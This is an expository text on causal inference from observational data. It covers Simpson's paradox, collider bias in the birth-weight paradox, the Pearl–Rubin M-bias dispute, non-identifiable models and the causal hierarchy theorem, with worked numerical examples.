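Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains why the reversal still strikes people as impossible. He cites a theorem that an action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation must make it more likely in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes, because both averages then use the same weights. No operation can change how large a patient's stone was beforehand, so if open surgery really is better for both small and large stones, it must be better overall. The theorem doesn't cover the two drugs, because they change how many patients have high blood pressure. Pearl infers from people's surprise that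 they read the figures as effects. He also says most people think a treatment can't harm both groups and still help the population, and he takes this as proof that they reason causally.

### Lindley and Novick's answer

Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had already shown in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (a 1979 report, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1981) that the same numbers can require opposite decisions. In their example, 40 patients received a treatment and 40 did not. Half of the treated patients recovered, against 40% of the untreated. But among men, 60% of the treated recovered against 70% of the untreated, and among women, 20% against 30%. Lindley and Novick prefer no treatment for a new patient, even one whose sex is unknown. They then apply the same numbers to white and black varieties of a plant, with high yield in place of recovery and tall and short plants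 in place of men and women. Here they prefer the white variety, which has the better overall yield, although it does worse among both tall and short plants.

Lindley and Novick justify these choices by exchangeability, an idea from Bruno de Finetti. Things are exchangeable in some respect, such as recovery, if shuffling them would not change your joint probabilities for their outcomes. In the medical case, they judge a new patient exchangeable with the recorded patients of the same sex who had the same treatment, so the four recovery rates carry over. To combine the rates, they also need the probability that the new patient is a man. Men made up 75% of the treated patients, but the choice of treatment for someone of unknown sex cannot depend on sex, so they use one half. The probability of recovery is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the treatment and 0.5 without it, as the adjustment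 formula would give. For the plants, they judge yield and height jointly exchangeable given the variety, so they use the overall rates.

Lindley and Novick treat the plants differently because yield and height both result from the variety planted. They notice that this involves causation, but decline to pursue it because the concept, "although widely used, does not seem to be well-defined". They quote Donald Rubin's definition from experimental design, in which a causal effect is the difference between what one unit would do under one treatment and under another. Rubin had pointed out that nobody can test this directly, because a unit usually cannot receive both. They still give a rule that relies on causes, which is to consider factors that exist before the treatment is allocated, such as sex, and ignore those that the allocation influences, such as height.

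Pearl answers that the direction of the arrow makes the difference, and that exchangeability only restates it in a less convenient form. In a 2001 essay, he calls exchangeability "cognitively formidable". He argues that statisticians accepted it because they could write it as a statement about probability, and distrusted plain causal claims partly because those are clear enough to argue with. Anyone can dispute whether a drug affects blood pressure, but few people could say whether 80 patients are exchangeable in recovery given sex. According to Pearl, Lindley later regretted choosing exchangeability. But exchangeability also covers whether the next patient resembles the recorded ones, which the back-door criterion leaves out. The adjustment formula gives the effect in the population that produced the records, so a hospital that sees different patients may get different results.

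The criterion also improves on the rule about what comes before treatment. Suppose richer patients are more likely to choose a drug and also eat better afterwards, diet affects recovery, and wealth affects recovery in no other way. Nobody has recorded wealth. Adjusting for diet blocks the path drug ← wealth → diet → recovery, and the drug doesn't influence diet, so the adjustment gives the right answer even though the patients ate after taking the drug. Conversely, adjusting for some variables that precede treatment creates bias.

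### Ignorability

Many statisticians and epidemiologists express the same requirement without a graph. They give each patient two potential outcomes, one for open surgery and one for the keyhole method. Each patient has only one treatment, so the other outcome remains unknown. They assume that X is independent of Y(x) given Z, where Y(x) is the outcome under treatment x, and call this ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with small stones, for instance, it requires that those who had open surgery would have done as well with the keyhole method as those who had it.

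The adjustment formula then takes three steps:

P(Y(x) = y) = Σ_z P(Y(x) = y|z) P(z) = Σ_z P(Y(x) = y|x, z) P(z) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z).

Ignorability allows us to condition on x as well without changing the probability. Replacing Y(x) with the observed outcome requires consistency, the assumption that the observed outcome of a patient who received x is Y(x). In a structural causal model, ignorability holds whenever Z meets the back-door criterion, because any remaining association between the treatment and Y(x) would have to run along a back-door path, and Z blocks all of these. Ignorability can also hold when the criterion fails, if hidden influences happen to cancel out.

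Randomizing treatment ensures ignorability. If a coin flip decides each patient's treatment, the treatment is independent of how that patient would fare under either one, and investigators don't need to know what else affects kidney stones. Wang and colleagues add that ignorability normally concerns a single effect, so an investigator can assume it without taking a position on how all the other variables are related.

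Ignorability is hard to judge directly from hospital records, because a urologist never sees how the open-surgery patients would have done with the other treatment. A graph breaks the question into smaller ones that a urologist can answer, such as whether surgeons considered a patient's age and whether age affects success. Once the graph is drawn, finding the sets of variables that meet the back-door criterion is mechanical. But the investigator has to justify leaving out each arrow or arc whose absence the result depends on.

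### What the 83% and 78% take for granted

The formula requires some patients of every kind under each treatment, a condition called positivity. Formally, P(x|z) must be greater than zero for every treatment x and every z that occurs. The smallest groups in the kidney stone study are the 80 patients with large stones who had the keyhole method and the 87 with small stones who had open surgery. If doctors had never used the keyhole method on large stones, the records would contain no success rate for that combination, and the investigator would have to guess one from other information. Adjusting for more variables makes empty groups more likely. Ten more yes-or-no variables would divide the 700 patients among 4,096 combinations, so most would be empty.

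Consistency is also questionable here, because "open surgery" covers several operations. The 83% figure applies to the mixture these surgeons used, and a hospital that performs only one of the operations could have a higher or lower success rate.

The weakest assumption is that nothing else influenced both the choice of treatment and its success. *Confounding* suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon may have influenced both. The date of the operation may have too. The records run from 1972 to 1985, and if the keyhole method became more common in those years while other care improved, that better care would account for part of its success.

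An invented example shows how much an unrecorded variable could matter. Suppose that some patients with large stones were also severely ill, that surgeons were reluctant to operate on them, and that nobody wrote the illness down. The totals match the real ones:

| Large stones only | Not severely ill | Severely ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 168 of 203 (83%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 192 of 263 (73%) |
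| Keyhole method | 18 of 20 (90%) | 37 of 60 (62%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |

The keyhole method is now better for both groups of patients with large stones. After adjusting for illness, the success rate for large stones is 68% with open surgery and 80% with the keyhole method. If illness made no difference for small stones, the overall rates become 81% for open surgery and 83% for the keyhole method, so the ranking reverses again. The back-door path treatment ← illness → success was open all along, but the recorded data would look the same if the path did not exist.

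Adjusting for another variable does not guarantee a better estimate, either. Pearl describes students who smoke and get higher grades than those who don't. Within each age group the smokers could have lower grades, and within each combination of age and parental income they could have higher ones again. Without causal knowledge, the investigator cannot tell when to stop adding variables. The size of an apparent effect does limit which hidden variables could explain it away. The statistician Jerome Cornfield argued that such a variable must be linked to the outcome at least as strongly as the treatment appears to be. Stone size easily meets this condition. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* reports that success rates differ by 16 percentage points between small and large stones and by 5 percentage points between the treatments.

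Random assignment prevents confounding by both recorded and unrecorded variables because it removes every arrow into the treatment. Lindley and Novick, as Bayesians, knew a theorem that seemed to make randomising unnecessary, and they thought a careful deliberate allocation could in principle do as well. They still saw a practical advantage in random allocation, because other people will also believe it is unrelated to sex or anything else that matters.

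## Birth weight, infant deaths and adjustment that creates bias

Adjusting for stone size removed a bias from the comparison of kidney stone treatments. In studies of smoking during pregnancy, however, adjusting for birth weight can create a bias large enough to make smoking look beneficial for the smallest babies.

According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy found in the 1960s that smokers' babies were more likely than non-smokers' babies to die in their first weeks, both overall and among babies above about 3,000 g. But among low-weight babies, those of smokers were less likely to die. US records for 1991 show the same pattern. Smokers' babies had higher risks of low birth weight, which usually means under 2,500 g, and of dying in infancy. Yet among low-weight babies, the death rate for smokers' babies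 was 0.79 times the rate for non-smokers' babies.

In 2006 epidemiologists used causal graphs to show that small babies of smokers could have a lower death rate than small babies of non-smokers even if smoking protected nobody. One theory had explained the lower rate by proposing that smoking protects small babies.

### Why a small baby is small

In the simplest such graph, smoking lowers birth weight and raises the risk of death. An unrecorded condition, such as a birth defect, does the same. Birth weight may or may not affect survival itself. No arrow points into smoking, so comparing all smokers' babies with all non-smokers' babies gives the effect of smoking. (Real smokers also differ from non-smokers in income and other ways, for which an investigator would have to adjust.) On the path

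smoking → birth weight ← birth defect → death

birth weight is a collider, so the path carries no association until somebody sorts the babies by weight.

*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an intuitive explanation by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. If the mother of a low-weight baby smoked, smoking is probably the reason the baby is small. If she did not, the reason must be something else, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be far more dangerous. Comparing the two groups of low-weight babies is therefore biased against the non-smokers' babies. Holmes reasoned in the same way when news of an earthquake made a burglary less likely.

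An invented example shows how this can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that a million smokers and a million non-smokers each have one baby, and that 1% of the babies in both groups have a serious defect. Among babies without a defect, 5% of non-smokers' babies and 10% of smokers' babies have a low weight. Among babies with one, the figures are 50% and 55%. Weight has no effect on survival. A baby without a defect dies with probability 0.4% if the mother does not smoke and 0.6% if she does, and a baby with a defect dies with probability 20% or 22%. Smoking therefore harms both kinds of baby. The deaths among low-weight babies are:

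| Low-weight babies | With a defect | Without a defect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers' | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 198 of 49,500 (0.4%) | 1,198 of 54,500 (2.2%) |
| Smokers' | 1,210 of 5,500 (22%) | 594 of 99,000 (0.6%) | 1,804 of 104,500 (1.7%) |

With these numbers, smokers' low-weight babies die at 0.79 times the rate of non-smokers' low-weight babies. This ratio matches the 1991 records, but many other sets of numbers would also give it. The rate is lower for smokers' babies because 5.3% of their low-weight babies have a defect, compared with 9.2% of the non-smokers'.

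Among all two million babies, smokers' babies die 1.37 times as often as non-smokers' babies. Adjusting for low birth weight with the adjustment formula lowers the ratio to 1.24. The whole fall is bias, because in this example none of smoking's harm works through low weight. In many studies, a fall like this would be mistaken for the part of the harm that does. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, call such adjustment for intermediate variables a common and unfortunate practice, and say it misleads even in randomised trials. Randomly assigning which women smoked would change nothing in the example, because smoking and defects are already independent.

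### How strong the hidden cause must be

The graph shows how a reversal could arise, but not whether a suitable hidden cause exists or is strong enough to produce it. The recorded data would look the same if smoking protected small babies.

In the example, the reversal depends on how deadly the defects are. If they killed 3% of affected babies born to non-smokers and 3.3% of those born to smokers, smokers' low-weight babies would die about 16% more often than non-smokers'. With the other numbers unchanged, the reversal appears only when the risk of death for non-smokers' babies with defects exceeds about 6%, which is 15 times the risk for non-smokers' babies without them.

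In simulations, hidden conditions alone could produce the steep rise in deaths among small babies at term, even if weight itself had no effect. Conditions affecting only 0.5% of babies were enough, provided that they lowered weight by 1.7 standard deviations and multiplied the risk of death by 160. Conditions that deadly do exist, and candidates include malformations, infections and chromosomal abnormalities. *Quantification of collider-stratification bias and the birthweight paradox* (2009) found that a harmful factor can appear protective, but only when the uncontrolled confounding between birth weight and death is substantial.

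A formula can also limit how large the bias could be. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, describe one that uses four risk ratios, which measure how strongly the hidden cause is related to the collider and to the outcome, in the exposed and in the unexposed. If all four ratios equal r, the bias cannot change the true risk ratio by more than a factor of

(r²/(2r − 1))².

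This is about 1.8 for r = 2 and 5.2 for r = 4. A factor of about 1.27 is enough to turn a true ratio of 1 into 0.79, so the formula does not rule out a fairly modest hidden cause. But it gives only the maximum bias, and the actual bias may be much smaller. The bias also tends to be small when the hidden cause is rare, which is why a rare defect has to be so deadly to produce such a ratio.

Collider bias may not fully explain a similar puzzle, in which obese people with certain diseases appear to survive longer than thinner people with the same disease. Some researchers blame collider bias because obesity and other risk factors both lead to the disease. *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* derives the size of the bias from equations. According to *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, the result shows that the bias is too small to explain the large differences that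 studies report.

### Other explanations for the crossing death rates

The same reversal appears in comparisons other than smoking. Death rates cross between twins and single babies, between babies of older and younger mothers, and between babies of women with and without high blood pressure. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* discusses a similar pattern for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that appears protective once investigators account for early delivery. These patterns make a special benefit of smoking for small babies an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that hidden birth defects are the right one.

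*Racial disparities in infant mortality* describes the Wilcox–Russell hypothesis that birth weight does not cause infant deaths. Suppose smoking made every baby 200 g lighter and did nothing else. A smoker's baby of 2,400 g would be as healthy as a non-smoker's baby of 2,600 g, and so healthier than most non-smokers' babies of its own weight. Total deaths would not change. If smoking also raised every baby's risk somewhat, smokers' babies would do worse overall but could still do better at low weights. The hypothesis is compatible with the collider explanation, because if weight does not cause death, something else must account for the high death rate of small babies. Researchers who analysed the pattern with causal graphs found three plausible models, one of which supports the hypothesis. In the other two, birth weight affects survival.

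Other epidemiologists object to the way the rates are calculated. The usual death rate for a given week of pregnancy divides deaths among babies delivered that week by the number of births. They would divide by all the fetuses still in the womb, since any of them could have been delivered or died. Suppose 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers are still pregnant at 30 weeks. That week 100 smokers deliver and 10 of the babies die, while 40 non-smokers deliver and 6 die. The smokers' babies have a lower death rate per birth, 10% against 15%, but a higher rate per fetus at risk, 10 per 10,000 against 6. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* attributes the crossing to the timing of births. High-risk groups deliver more babies early, including more that are in no particular danger, and these lower the death rate per birth.

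### Adjusting for everything measured beforehand

Lindley and Novick's rule about what comes before treatment would already exclude birth weight, because smoking influences it. But a collider can also exist before treatment, and researchers argued angrily in the journal *Statistics in Medicine* over whether to adjust for one.

It began with a 2007 article by Donald Rubin, who argued that observational studies should imitate randomised experiments. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (Rubin, 2008) also argued that investigators should design the comparison without looking at outcomes, and should often reject a data set because it lacks important characteristics or because the treated and untreated groups overlap too little. Random assignment tends to balance all the characteristics people have before treatment, so Rubin wanted observational studies to balance all the recorded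 ones. One tool for this is the propensity score, a person's probability of receiving the treatment given those recorded characteristics. Matching treated and untreated people with similar scores makes the two groups similar in all the characteristics used to calculate the score.

In 2008 Ian Shrier asked Rubin in a letter whether this could leave more bias than a crude comparison, even with unlimited data. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, answered that it could. With enough data, matching on the score gives the same answer as adjusting directly for the characteristics in it, so it has the same bias if one of them is a collider. Shrier's example was a graph whose only path between treatment X and outcome Y is

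X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y,

where Z is recorded and U₁ and U₂ are not. With U₁ and U₂ drawn above the other three, it looks like the letter M. The treatment has no effect, and the crude comparison correctly finds none, because the collider Z blocks the path. Adjusting for Z opens it.

In *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, Pearl (2009) found a possible case in Rubin's own work on US tobacco litigation. The first characteristic in Rubin's list was seat-belt use, which affects neither smoking nor lung disease. Seat-belt use may reflect a person's attitude to social norms, which may also affect smoking, and their attitude to health, which may also affect the risk of lung disease. If the two attitudes are independent, the causal graph of these variables is shaped like an M.

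Rubin did not deny that conditioning on a variable can link two independent ones. His 2009 reply, which Pearl quotes, makes three arguments. First, nobody would accept a study that left men and women unbalanced between the treated and untreated groups, so it would be arbitrary to leave other recorded characteristics unbalanced. Second, the M-shaped case is rare, because the unadjusted comparison is correct only if hidden imbalances cancel exactly, which Rubin compared to balancing a cone on its tip. Third, he argued that Bayesian statistics requires conditioning on everything observed, and he called leaving something out "nonscientific ad hockery". *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) gives another reason from Rubin's work, which is that assumptions such as ignorability generally seem easier to accept when they are conditional on more information.

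Pearl's example of two coins and a bell shows what they disagree about. Someone tosses two fair coins, and the bell rings with probability 0.75 if they match and stays silent if they do not. Whenever it rings, the coins match. When it is silent, they match only 20% of the time. The bell rings in 37.5% of tosses, and

0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5,

so the coins match half the time overall, as independent coins should. Somebody who looks only at the two groups might regard this as a remarkable cancellation. Somebody who knows how coins work expects it, whatever the bell does. For Pearl, independence in an M-shaped graph is of this second kind. It follows from the absence of a connection and does not require finely tuned numbers.

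Pearl's analogy is right about coins, but attitudes are less obviously independent. He accepted that a pure M may be rare. More practically, he argued that large studies contain many variables that are merely associated with treatment and outcome, and that without a model no one can tell whether adjusting for one of them will increase or reduce the bias. He also rejected the Bayesian argument. Someone who wants to predict whether a seat-belt user smokes should use the information about seat belts. But a Bayesian estimating the average effect of smoking in the whole population can use the knowledge that Z is a collider to leave Z out, just as Bayesians already leave out variables on the causal path from treatment to outcome.

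Rubin remained unpersuaded by graphs. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda): Rubin on Rubin and Campbell*, he cites this exchange as an example of the "bad practical advice" they can encourage. Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, tried to mediate on his blog in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (2009). Pearl's *Resolution is Fast Approaching* (2009) set out what he and Gelman had come to agree on. Both thought investigators should screen variables before putting them into a propensity score. Gelman added that Rubin would include troublesome variables in a full statistical model, just not as ordinary predictors. Pearl agreed that a complete Bayesian model could handle them safely, because it would contain the causal knowledge that the simple rule leaves out. This narrows the dispute considerably, although Rubin took no part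 in the agreement.

### How large the bias is

Neither side had calculated how much damage the adjustment would usually do. Ding and Miratrix did so for linear equations like Wright's, with every variable rescaled to have variance 1. Let a and b be the strengths of the arrows from U₁ to X and Z, and c and d the strengths of the arrows from U₂ to Z and Y. Then X and Z have covariance ab, Z and Y have covariance cd, and X and Y have covariance 0. A regression of Y on X and Z gives X the coefficient

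(Cov(X, Y) − Cov(X, Z) Cov(Z, Y)) / (1 − Cov(X, Z)²) = −abcd / (1 − (ab)²).

The true coefficient is 0, so this is all bias. The bias is small when the four relationships are weak, because their strengths are multiplied together. It is −0.0016 if all four strengths are 0.2 and −0.0082 if they are 0.3, but −0.07 at 0.5 and −0.32 at 0.7.

Departures from a pure M can also favour adjustment. If Z itself influences X and Y, as a real confounder would, and all six arrows have strength 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. Adjustment can also help if U₁ and U₂ are correlated, because income or family background affects both attitudes. If their correlation ρ and the strengths of the M's four arrows are all 0.2, adjustment removes about 29% of the bias. Ding and Miratrix think a similar correlation is likely in the seat-belt example. They add that attitudes to health probably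 influence smoking directly, which also favours adjustment. They conclude that, except in extreme cases, adjusting for everything measured before treatment is reasonable in linear systems.

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. He compared the bias that adjustment creates in a pure M with the confounding that it might remove when the attitudes are correlated. He put the bias at 21% to 33% of the confounding when the relevant strengths are between 0.2 and 0.3, and at 94% to 137% when they are between 0.6 and 0.7. These figures appear to omit a square in the denominator. The formula above gives 20% to 30% and 69% to 92%, so the bias is still far from negligible at the upper end.

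Pearl also pointed out that the two biases reinforce each other if U₁ and U₂ are positively correlated but affect Z in opposite directions. His claim that adjustment would then always increase the bias is too strong. With a = 0.2, b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and ρ = −0.5, the product bcρ is also negative, but adjustment reduces the bias by about 13%, because Z mainly reflects U₁ and so partly substitutes for it.

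In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) agreed that the bias can be large if relationships are nearly deterministic or the signs are unfavourable. They objected that Pearl had compared two different situations, one with correlated attitudes and one without. For the same ρ and strengths of 0.2, they reported that unfavourable signs make adjustment worse by 17%, although their formula gives 13%. They had found no example in the literature with the unfavourable signs, which is some evidence that such cases are uncommon, but they had reviewed only a handful of examples.

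Results for other kinds of data are similar. Banack and colleagues report work by Flanders and Ye in which the bias from an M was typically under 5%, but reached 10% to 25% when some of the variables were very common or interacted. The bias is usually larger when the treatment and the outcome influence the collider directly, and in that case it can be as large as ordinary confounding. For variables measured before treatment, leaving out a real confounder is therefore usually a greater risk than adjusting for a collider. VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed adjusting for every such variable that causes the treatment, the outcome or both, which requires less knowledge than drawing a full graph. Their rule would leave out seat-belt use, which causes neither. An investigator who suspects that seat-belt use is a proxy for something important can put plausible strengths for the relationships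 into Ding and Miratrix's formulas to see whether adjustment is likely to help.

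## Two models of a treatment that fit the same data

To use Ding and Miratrix's formulas, an investigator must first choose strengths for relationships that nobody has measured. Even unlimited records would not always determine these strengths. For example, Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models of a treatment X and recovery Y, both yes-or-no variables, that generate identical records. But the treatment has no effect in one model and would cure a quarter of all patients in the other.

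Both models start from two independent fair coins, U₁ and U₂, for each patient. In the no-effect model, one coin decides who receives the treatment and the other decides who recovers:

X = U₁, Y = U₂.

In the hidden-cause model, U₁ influences both variables. A patient receives the treatment if the two coins agree. Patients with U₁ = 1 recover in any case, while patients with U₁ = 0 recover only if U₂ = 1 and they receive the treatment. The four equally likely results of the tosses work out as follows:

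| U₁, U₂ | No-effect model: X, Y | No-effect model: Y under do(X = 1) | Hidden-cause model: X, Y | Hidden-cause model: Y under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In both models each combination of treatment and recovery appears in exactly one row, so each has probability 1/4. Half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. But if somebody gives everyone the treatment, half the patients recover in the no-effect model and three quarters in the hidden-cause model. If nobody receives it, half recover in both.

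The patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 account for the difference. They are the only ones the treatment would cure, and in the hidden-cause model they never receive it. It goes only to patients who would recover anyway and patients it cannot help, so the records show no benefit. A treatment can therefore have an effect even when the data show no association between treatment and recovery.

This example depends on an exact balance. If U₂ equaled 1 with probability 0.6, 60% of the treated and 40% of the untreated would recover in the hidden-cause model. Investigators who learn graphs from data often rule out such balances by assuming faithfulness. But the same difficulty arises when treatment and recovery are clearly associated.

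### An arrow and a hidden common cause

Both models fit a graph with an arrow from X to Y and a dashed arc between them, because arrows and arcs allow influences without requiring them. An earlier pair of models, based on Wright's equation, showed that the effect is not identifiable from this graph. With yes-or-no variables, we can see exactly what information the records lack.

Divide the patients into those who took the treatment of their own accord and those who did not. If everybody had to take it, the recovery rate would be

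P(Y = 1|do(X = 1)) = P(X = 1) P(Y = 1|X = 1) + P(X = 0) q,

where q is the share of the untreated who would have recovered with the treatment. The records give every quantity in this formula except q. To build a model with any q you like, let a hidden variable decide who takes the treatment, and let it also enter the equation for recovery. Then add a clause to that equation which applies only to patients whose treatment differs from what the hidden variable decided. Such patients never appear in the records, because the hidden variable always gets its way there. They appear only when somebody intervenes, and the clause can give them any recovery rate at all.

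In the coin example the formula becomes 1/4 + q/2. The no-effect model has q = 1/2 and the hidden-cause model has q = 1. A third model, in which the treatment is harmful, has q = 0. In that model, none of the untreated patients would recover if treated, and only a quarter of all patients would recover if everyone had the treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a second pair of models. In both, half the patients take the treatment, and a quarter of them recover, compared with four fifths of the untreated. If everyone took it, 5/8 would recover in one model and 1/4 in the other. The formula gives these figures with q = 1 and q = 1/4. Applying the same reasoning to withholding the treatment shows that the treatment could lower the recovery rate by as much as 77.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 22.5. So even a strong association does not settle the direction of the effect. More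 records would give more precise estimates of the quarter and the four fifths, but they would not help estimate q, because the untreated patients never took the treatment.

A similar construction limits what researchers can learn by comparing hospitals. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) consider patients who have the same computer-generated summary of their health records but die more often at one hospital than at another. The disease may take a different course there, or its patients may be sicker in ways the summary doesn't show. In their worked example, outcomes differ by 9.6 percentage points between hospitals although the biology is identical. They prove that whenever a model with shared biology produces such a gap, a model with different biology produces the same data. Finding no gap does not establish shared biology either. Better measurement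 can help. For a condition that is either present or absent, two tests with independent errors are enough if the condition is more common at some hospitals than at others, but researchers then have to justify the assumption that the errors are independent.

### A Bayesian with two models

Suppose that a Bayesian physician believes in the no-effect model with probability 0.7 and in the hidden-cause model with probability 0.3. Her estimate of the recovery rate if everyone were treated is

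0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575.

When she reads the records, Bayes' rule multiplies her odds on the two models by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. Both models give any particular sequence of n records probability (1/4)ⁿ, so that ratio is 1. Her odds stay at 0.7 to 0.3 and her estimate stays at 0.575, however many records she reads. A colleague who starts with the opposite odds estimates 0.675, and the records don't change that estimate either.

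On ordinary statistical questions, by contrast, more data brings differing estimates together. Suppose the two physicians disagree about the recovery rate among patients who happen to receive the treatment. One expects 70% and the other 30%, each with as much confidence as ten earlier patients would justify. After 500 of 1,000 treated patients recover, their estimates are 50.2% and 49.8%.

This contrast is one reason Pearl called himself "only a half-Bayesian" in his 2001 essay. Besides doubting that probabilities can express everything people know, he no longer believed that wrong initial beliefs always lose their influence as data accumulate. A wrong initial belief about the effect of smoking on lung cancer, for example, keeps some of its influence no matter how many non-experimental records are collected.

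Pearl compares a probability distribution to a precise description of a solid object's shape. The description is enough to work out how the object looks from any angle, but not how it would deform under an intervention such as squeezing, because that depends on what it is made of. He concludes that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had made this point in 1989 with the slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

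One can reply that none of this is a reason to be half a Bayesian, because the no-effect and hidden-cause models are hypotheses like any others, and the physician held and updated probabilities for them. Her estimate can also guide a decision. The treatment harms nobody in either model, so she should give it if it is free and has no side effects.

This reply works best when some of the data come from an experiment, because both models fit even a million observational records equally well. Suppose the physician assigns the treatment to 20 patients regardless of their condition, and 15 recover. That result is about 13.7 times as probable under the hidden-cause model as under the no-effect model. The probability of the hidden-cause model rises from 0.3 to 0.85, and her estimate rises to 0.71.

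Updating on records alone can also favour one model over another when the models predict different records. Suppose a Bayesian allowed for every possible bias of the coins, rather than only fair ones. If treatment and recovery stayed independent over a long series of records, she would come to favour a graph with neither arrow nor arc, because independence would be an unlikely coincidence under the other graphs. Similar reasoning underlies faithfulness. It would not help her choose between an arrow, an arc or both if treatment and recovery were associated.

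She can learn something from the records even when the effect is not identifiable. Before she sees any, the recovery rate under treatment might be anywhere from 0 to 1. Once she knows that each combination has probability 1/4, the rate must lie between 1/4 and 3/4. However many more records she sees, her beliefs about where it lies within that range will depend on her starting assumptions. *A Bayesian Solution to the M-Bias Problem* (2019) applies a related idea. It uses one part of a model for the observed patients and another for those who will receive an intervention, with parameters that can carry information between them. It finds that the resulting probabilities reflect what the data cannot identify, and conjectures that this approach can identify effects under the same conditions as causal graphs.

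The reply therefore shows that a Bayesian can reason about causal models but still needs causal assumptions. The physician's assumptions are the odds of 0.7 to 0.3 and her choice of models. If she gave the no-effect model a probability of 0.5, the hidden-cause model 0.2 and the harmful model 0.3, her estimate would be 0.475. That is below the 0.5 she expects without treatment, so she would withhold the treatment, although the records have not changed.

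Pearl would probably accept most of this. He notes that Bayesians who draw decision trees already need P(y|do(x)) for the branches that follow a decision and P(y|x) for those that follow a chance event. They can judge the two separately, as long as their judgements are consistent. For example, P(y|do(x)) cannot be less than P(x, y), which is 1/4 in the coin example. In his view, a graph is a compact way to keep many such judgements consistent, so Bayesians have no reason to distrust it.

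### The causal hierarchy theorem

The physician's difficulty is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues make this precise using Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. For a given model, a level collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on all questions at the lower level also agrees with it on all questions at the higher level. If doing collapsed into seeing, perfect knowledge of the observational distribution would settle the effect of every intervention. Informally, their causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost every structural causal model, no level collapses into a lower one.

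The formal version defines "almost" exactly. It covers all models without loops that share a finite set of variables with finitely many values. Each model determines a probability for every statement about what would happen under any combination of interventions, and a finite list of K numbers records them all. Models with the same list count as one. The possible lists form a convex region inside the K-dimensional cube [0, 1]ᴷ, and this region has a volume. By the theorem, the lists for which some level collapses have a total volume of zero, just as a line on a dartboard has no area. If a model is picked at random using any smooth distribution, the probability that some level collapses is therefore zero.

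To show that observational data do not determine the effects of interventions, it is enough to find a second model with the same observational distribution and different effects. Such a model always exists. If the variables are associated, a model with no arrows between them can reproduce the distribution through a single hidden variable that determines them all, and in that model intervening on one variable changes no other. If the true model has no effects, a model with only arrows between the observed variables reproduces the same associations and has effects. If the variables are all independent, one can add an influence that a hidden cause conceals, as in the hidden-cause model.

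The proof separates imagining from doing by altering the true model slightly. It takes two settings of the hidden variables for which some variable would respond differently to an intervention, and swaps the responses in a small share of cases. Every experiment still gives the same totals, but the combinations of responses within individual patients change.

The word "almost" is needed only because the second part requires some randomness in how the variables are related. For example, if a fair coin sets a switch and a lamp always copies the switch, any model that matches this one on every observation and experiment must also have the lamp copy the switch in every case. It therefore gives the same answer about whether the lamp would have been off if the switch had been down. Reliable machines often behave like this, so a volume of zero does not mean that such systems are rare in practice.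 The first part holds for every model, so observational data alone never settle every question about interventions.

Causal inference from observational data is still possible under the theorem, which applies to someone who has only lower-level data. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, many of the best-known results in the field show which assumptions can supply what those data lack. If the physician knew that patients had received the treatment at random, she could leave out the arc, which would exclude the hidden-cause model and leave 1/2 as the only possible answer. A general test can decide, for any graph, whether its assumptions are enough. Lower-level data can also partly answer some higher-level questions on their own. The records, for example, showed that at least a quarter of patients would recover under treatment.

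Bareinboim and colleagues also apply the three levels to machine learning. They place supervised and unsupervised learning, which find patterns in data, at the level of seeing, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, at the level of doing. In one of their invented examples, patients choose between an AI doctor and a human one, and 90% of those who choose the AI survive, against 80% of those who choose the human. A system trained on these records could predict survival accurately, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that everyone should see the AI, because 89% would survive if everyone did, against 94% if everyone saw the human. Training data are more than observational when somebody set the relevant variables on purpose, as in a randomised trial, or when the learner chose its own actions and hidden causes of the outcome did not influence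 its choices. Logs of other people's decisions are still observational, even though they record actions. Written reports of trials are a mixed case, because they contain the results of interventions that somebody else carried out.

### The same trials and a different patient

In a third model by Bareinboim and colleagues, here called the split-response model, U₁ again determines who receives the treatment. A treated patient recovers if U₂ = 1, and an untreated patient recovers if U₂ = 0. Each combination of treatment and outcome again has probability 1/4 in the records. Half of patients recover whether everyone receives the treatment or nobody does. So neither the records nor a randomised trial can distinguish this model from the no-effect model.

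In both models, a patient takes the treatment and dies (X = 1, Y = 0) only when U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0. Without the treatment, this patient would still have died under the no-effect model but would have survived under the split-response model. A court that wanted to know whether the treatment was to blame would therefore get opposite answers from the two models, each with certainty.

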